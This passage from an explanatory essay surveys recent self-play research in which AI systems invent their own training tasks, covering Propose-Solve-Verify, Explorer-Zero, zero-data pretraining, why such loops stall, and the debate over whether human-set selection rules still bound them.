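*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids that confusion by using a formal verifier for the programming language Rust. The proposer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the verifier checks the proof. The proposer also receives examples of earlier specifications, each labelled with how hard it was for the solver.

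The seed specifications came from 274 problems that people had written. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on these and on its own new specifications attempted a separate set of 78 problems. It solved 25 per cent at the first attempt and 42 per cent within ten. A model trained in the same way, but without inventing new specifications, solved 11 and 31 per cent. The gain over this second model at ten attempts suggests that the new specifications did more than make the model's usual answers more reliable, although ten attempts is a weak test of what a model can solve.

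Verification mattered most. When Wilf and colleagues trained on every proposed solution, right or wrong, the first-attempt score fell from 25 to 11 per cent. Keeping the examples shown to the proposer fixed made its specifications more repetitive and lowered the average across all tests by about a tenth. Removing the difficulty labels lowered it by about a twentieth. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, with average success rates of 55 per cent for specifications meant to be easy and 36 per cent for those meant to be hard.

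Checking answers perfectly doesn't ensure that the task is a good one. For example, if a specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer acts before it sets a task. In a simulated household, for example, it might find a mug, wash it and put it on a shelf. The system saves the household's state after each part, and the proposer describes the task in words. The solver sees only that description. It gets full credit for reaching the same final state and partial credit for reaching the saved states along the way, so the check needs no answer key.

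A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way, without any human-written tasks, completed 85 per cent of a standard set of household tasks. It had completed 17 per cent before training, and it reached 96 per cent when trained on human-written tasks. A 30-billion-parameter model completed 60 per cent of a set of tasks that involved using several phone apps, close to the 63 per cent it reached when trained on human-written tasks.

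On a set of simulated science experiments, the solver scored 5 per cent when the proposer wrote tasks without first acting in the environment, slightly worse than with no training. Letting the proposer act first raised the score to 25 per cent, and adding partial credit raised it to 43 per cent. Partial credit also changed the tasks, so it may not account for all of the second gain. These results are good evidence that a system can replace human task-writers within a given environment. The environment stays the same, though, and the proposer sets only tasks that it has just carried out.

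### Starting without human text

All these language-model systems start from a model trained on human writing, and most of their topics and ideas about good exercises presumably come from there. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, remove that starting point. They use two small networks with random parameters. A generator writes programs, and a learner tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, pictures and sound as bytes.)

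The programs use eight very simple instructions, such as "add one to this number", "move right" and "repeat". In principle these are enough to express any computation. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations of instructions. Every string of symbols counts as a valid program, so even a random generator produces output. For example, the program

+[.++]

starts with zero, adds one, and then repeatedly prints the number and adds two. It prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

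At first the generator chooses each symbol almost at random until it picks the one that ends the program. With 19 symbols, a particular program of n symbols has a probability of 19⁻ⁿ, so a given short program is far more likely than a given long one. This is a version of the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's 1964 idea of treating simple explanations as more likely before any evidence is seen. The six-symbol program above, plus the end symbol, turns up about once in 894 million draws.

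Reinforcement learning then changes which programs the generator writes. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would fail, because random noise is always hard to predict. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward output that would push the learner further along the path it has been taking. For each parameter j of the learner, let g_j be how sharply its error on the output changes with that parameter, d_j how far the parameter has moved since the halfway point of training so far, and s_j a scaling factor. The reward is

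r = |Σ g_j × s_j × d_j|.

Suppose the learner has two parameters, which have moved by 2 and −1, and both scaling factors are 1. If an output has gradients of −0.5 and 0.2, the reward is |−1 − 0.2| = 1.2. An output with gradients of 0.3 and 0.6 has a larger effect on the learner, but the reward is |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 because the effect is unrelated to what the learner has been learning. The reward is also almost zero for output the learner has already mastered, because its gradients are close to zero.

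By round 512, the generator had written programs that printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers also drew 164 million random programs, far more than 512 rounds' worth, and found none that printed any of these four types of sequence. However, the shortcuts made some of the sequences easier to reach. One of the ten shortcuts triples a number and puts the result in the next position, so a program can print 1, 3, 9, 27 by repeating it in a single loop.

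The learner predicted text, pictures and sound better than chance without training on any of them. Blind guessing takes 8 bits per byte. On web text, a group of four one-million-parameter learners needed 5.34 bits per byte, which is like choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes instead of 256. Learners trained on random programs needed 7.75. On simple melodies, the group of four needed 2.20 and the learners trained on random programs needed 7.09.

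A table of how often each character occurs in English would predict text in under 5 bits per byte, but the learner has never seen English and must work out which bytes are common from the passage itself. Many of the bytes in the melody test only record that the last note continues, so a learner can score fairly well by copying. Performance improved steadily with size, but all the learners had fewer than 25 million parameters.

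The self-play learners could also pick up a rule from examples without further training. After enough examples, they reversed strings and looked up entries in a small dictionary almost perfectly. When adding two numbers, they first copied earlier bytes, then got the lower half of each answer right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. Learners trained on random programs could do little of this. Those trained on sentences from artificial grammars did well on the dictionary task and were better than the self-play learners at predicting text and code, but worse with pictures, music and speech.

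Cowsik and colleagues distinguish structure that appears in many kinds of data from facts about a particular world. Computation can generate such structure, but no amount of it will give the learner a fact such as the name of a river. They also acknowledge that they picked the reward after trying others, and that they used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Although the learner's training data contained nothing that people had written, people used natural data to judge which version of the system was best.

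### Where the loops stall

So far, systems that invent their own tasks tend to stop improving as training continues, which suggests that inventing tasks does not remove the limit set by a fixed objective. Kwan and colleagues say that OpenSIR levels off after extended training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the Absolute Zero paper that the system's proposer tended to write programs that simply return their input. It also reports that R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined.

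Their explanation is that a loop improves only if each round's tasks contain more structure that the current model can learn, which they measure as epiplexity. A task the model has mastered has no such structure left, and one far beyond the model looks like noise. They ran a loop modelled on Absolute Zero and measured the structure in its tasks during training. The amount rose and fell instead of growing steadily, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into a few patterns.

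This diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment was small and doesn't show that the lack of learnable structure caused the decline. Tasks may instead lose structure because the model is getting worse. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend passing the solver's improvements on to the proposer, enlarging the model as it learns and letting it seek outside information, but they haven't yet shown that a loop with all three keeps going. If the outside information is a library of human documents, using it also brings back the dependence on people that self-made tasks were supposed to end.

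The range of topics also narrows. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, asked several leading language models to write a thousand tasks each without any examples. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. DeepSeek-V4's tasks scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5's 11.1, while 175 seed tasks from an earlier project scored 20.0. When the team started from all the seed tasks, the score rose to 29.1. Models can therefore produce more variety than their examples contain, but they seem to need the examples to do it.

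Yu and colleagues also surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in areas where a program can check the answer, such as maths and code. The good results so far are therefore little evidence of how well self-play would work in fields where nobody has a reliable check.

### Doing without a verifier

Some recent work tries to remove the need for a check. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has to solve one hard programming problem and can't test its answers. The model first writes related, easier exercises and trains on them. For each exercise, it writes a program, runs it to get the outputs, and then writes a problem statement to match. The outputs are correct by definition, because the exercise is to reproduce what the program does.

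One study tested an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that it solved sometimes, but less than 70 per cent of the time. Training on exercises the model set itself raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, without any check on answers to the target problem. The method didn't work reliably when the model almost never solved the target problem to begin with, as one would expect if the seed model sets the limit. It still needs a Python interpreter to check the exercises, so it removes only the verifier for the target problem.

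Agreement among a model's own answers is a poor test of correctness when the answers are complicated. The *Explorer-Zero* paper adapted R-Zero to household tasks by treating the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct. The resulting model completed 24 per cent of the tasks, while Explorer-Zero, which checks the solver's result against a state the proposer had reached, completed 85 per cent.

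Another option is to let a language model judge the work. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 pairs of answers in which the worse one had a superficial advantage, such as greater length or a more confident tone. Without guidance, the judges chose the better answer between 36 and 54 per cent of the time on average, so none did much better than chance. An explicit list of criteria raised this to between 64 and 84 per cent. But writing the list means deciding in advance what counts as good, as setting an objective normally does.

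### The regress objection

A critic can argue that these systems still have a fixed objective even though they invent tasks, because the rule for choosing tasks is itself an objective that people set. The next table shows the part of the proposer's reward that depends on difficulty, assuming ten attempts at each task.

| Share of the solver's attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | Explorer-Zero and Test-Time Self-Play | OpenSIR |
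|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal task differs between systems, and in each case the designers chose the curve that defines it. A system that could change its own curve would need a rule for doing so, which people would also have written.

The way a system describes tasks is also fixed. POET can only make obstacle courses, and Absolute Zero can only ask about Python programs.

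The critic can add that any sense of what is worth pursuing comes from people. OpenSIR measures variety with a model trained on human text. Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune made this dependence explicit in 2023 with OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness". They worried that a system rewarding only learning could spend forever on trivial variations, such as collecting six stones after it has learned to collect five. OMNI therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. This is sensible engineering, but it makes one of the main methods for escaping human objectives depend on a model of human taste.

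The objection leaves out a difference between the two kinds of rule. AlphaZero's objective gives a win the same value throughout training. In a system that sets its own tasks, the same task can be worthless at first because the solver never succeeds, valuable later, and worthless again once the solver has mastered it. So the rule stays fixed, but the tasks it rewards change during training, in an order nobody chose in advance.

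### How much a loose bound excludes

Defenders can also accept that a bound exists but argue that it doesn't matter if it excludes nothing anyone would want. A finite alphabet allows only finitely many million-character novels, but that limit has never left a novelist with nothing to write. Natural selection has favoured whatever reproduces for billions of years, and eyes, wings and brains evolved under that single rule.

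Whether this reply works depends on the part of the system. For the description of tasks, it fails for POET but works well for the zero-data system. The zero-data system's 18 instructions can form about 10³⁷ programs of 30 instructions each. A training run covers about 34 billion bytes of output, or some 8 million full-length outputs, so it tries a negligible share of those programs. The language excludes almost nothing of interest, and the difficulty is finding the good programs.

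The selection rule matters a great deal. Comparing the learner with its state one step earlier, instead of at the halfway point, raised the zero-data system's loss on text from 5.34 to 6.39 bits per byte. Rewarding the actual fall in the learner's error, a seemingly similar rule, raised it to 7.40, nearly as bad as random programs. OpenSIR likewise lost most of its benefit when one threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.1. These rules permit an enormous range of tasks, but which tasks a system finds depends heavily on details that people adjusted after seeing results.

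The dependence on human taste is harder to measure. OpenSIR's problems spread from arithmetic and algebra to calculus and statistics, all established school or university subjects. The seed model may have steered it towards what people already teach. But calculus is useful whoever invents it, so a system with no human text might arrive there too, as AlphaGo Zero arrived at human joseki. The zero-data system's output isn't advanced enough to show which explanation is right. The reply therefore succeeds as a point of logic, but the systems built so far stay well inside their bounds and depend on people to choose where they search.

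### A result that would settle it

Like the zero-data system, a convincing test would start from random networks and a language that can express any computation. The researchers would choose the selection rule and all the settings before the run, without consulting human data, and keep them unchanged throughout. They would run the system through several tenfold increases in computing power, enlarging its networks along the way.

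Researchers could check whether a system that sets its own tasks remains open-ended by training new learners on everything it had produced up to various dates and testing them on what came later. Cowsik and colleagues ran a small version of this test, training new learners on programs from successive stages of the generator's training. Each later collection contained more learnable structure, and learners trained on it predicted text, sound and pictures better. It is unclear whether this trend would continue after a thousand times as much computation.

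The researchers would also need to look for results of independent value, such as faster algorithms or proofs of theorems that mathematicians care about, because a system could produce endless novelty by elaborating arbitrary puzzles. Experts should assess these results without knowing where they came from. The researchers should also run several copies of the system with different selection rules. If copies with quite different rules kept arriving at the same valuable ideas, the rules would have kept the search going without determining what it found. The critics would be right that the designers' choices still set the limit if each copy found only what its own rule favoured, or if progress stopped until people changed the rule.
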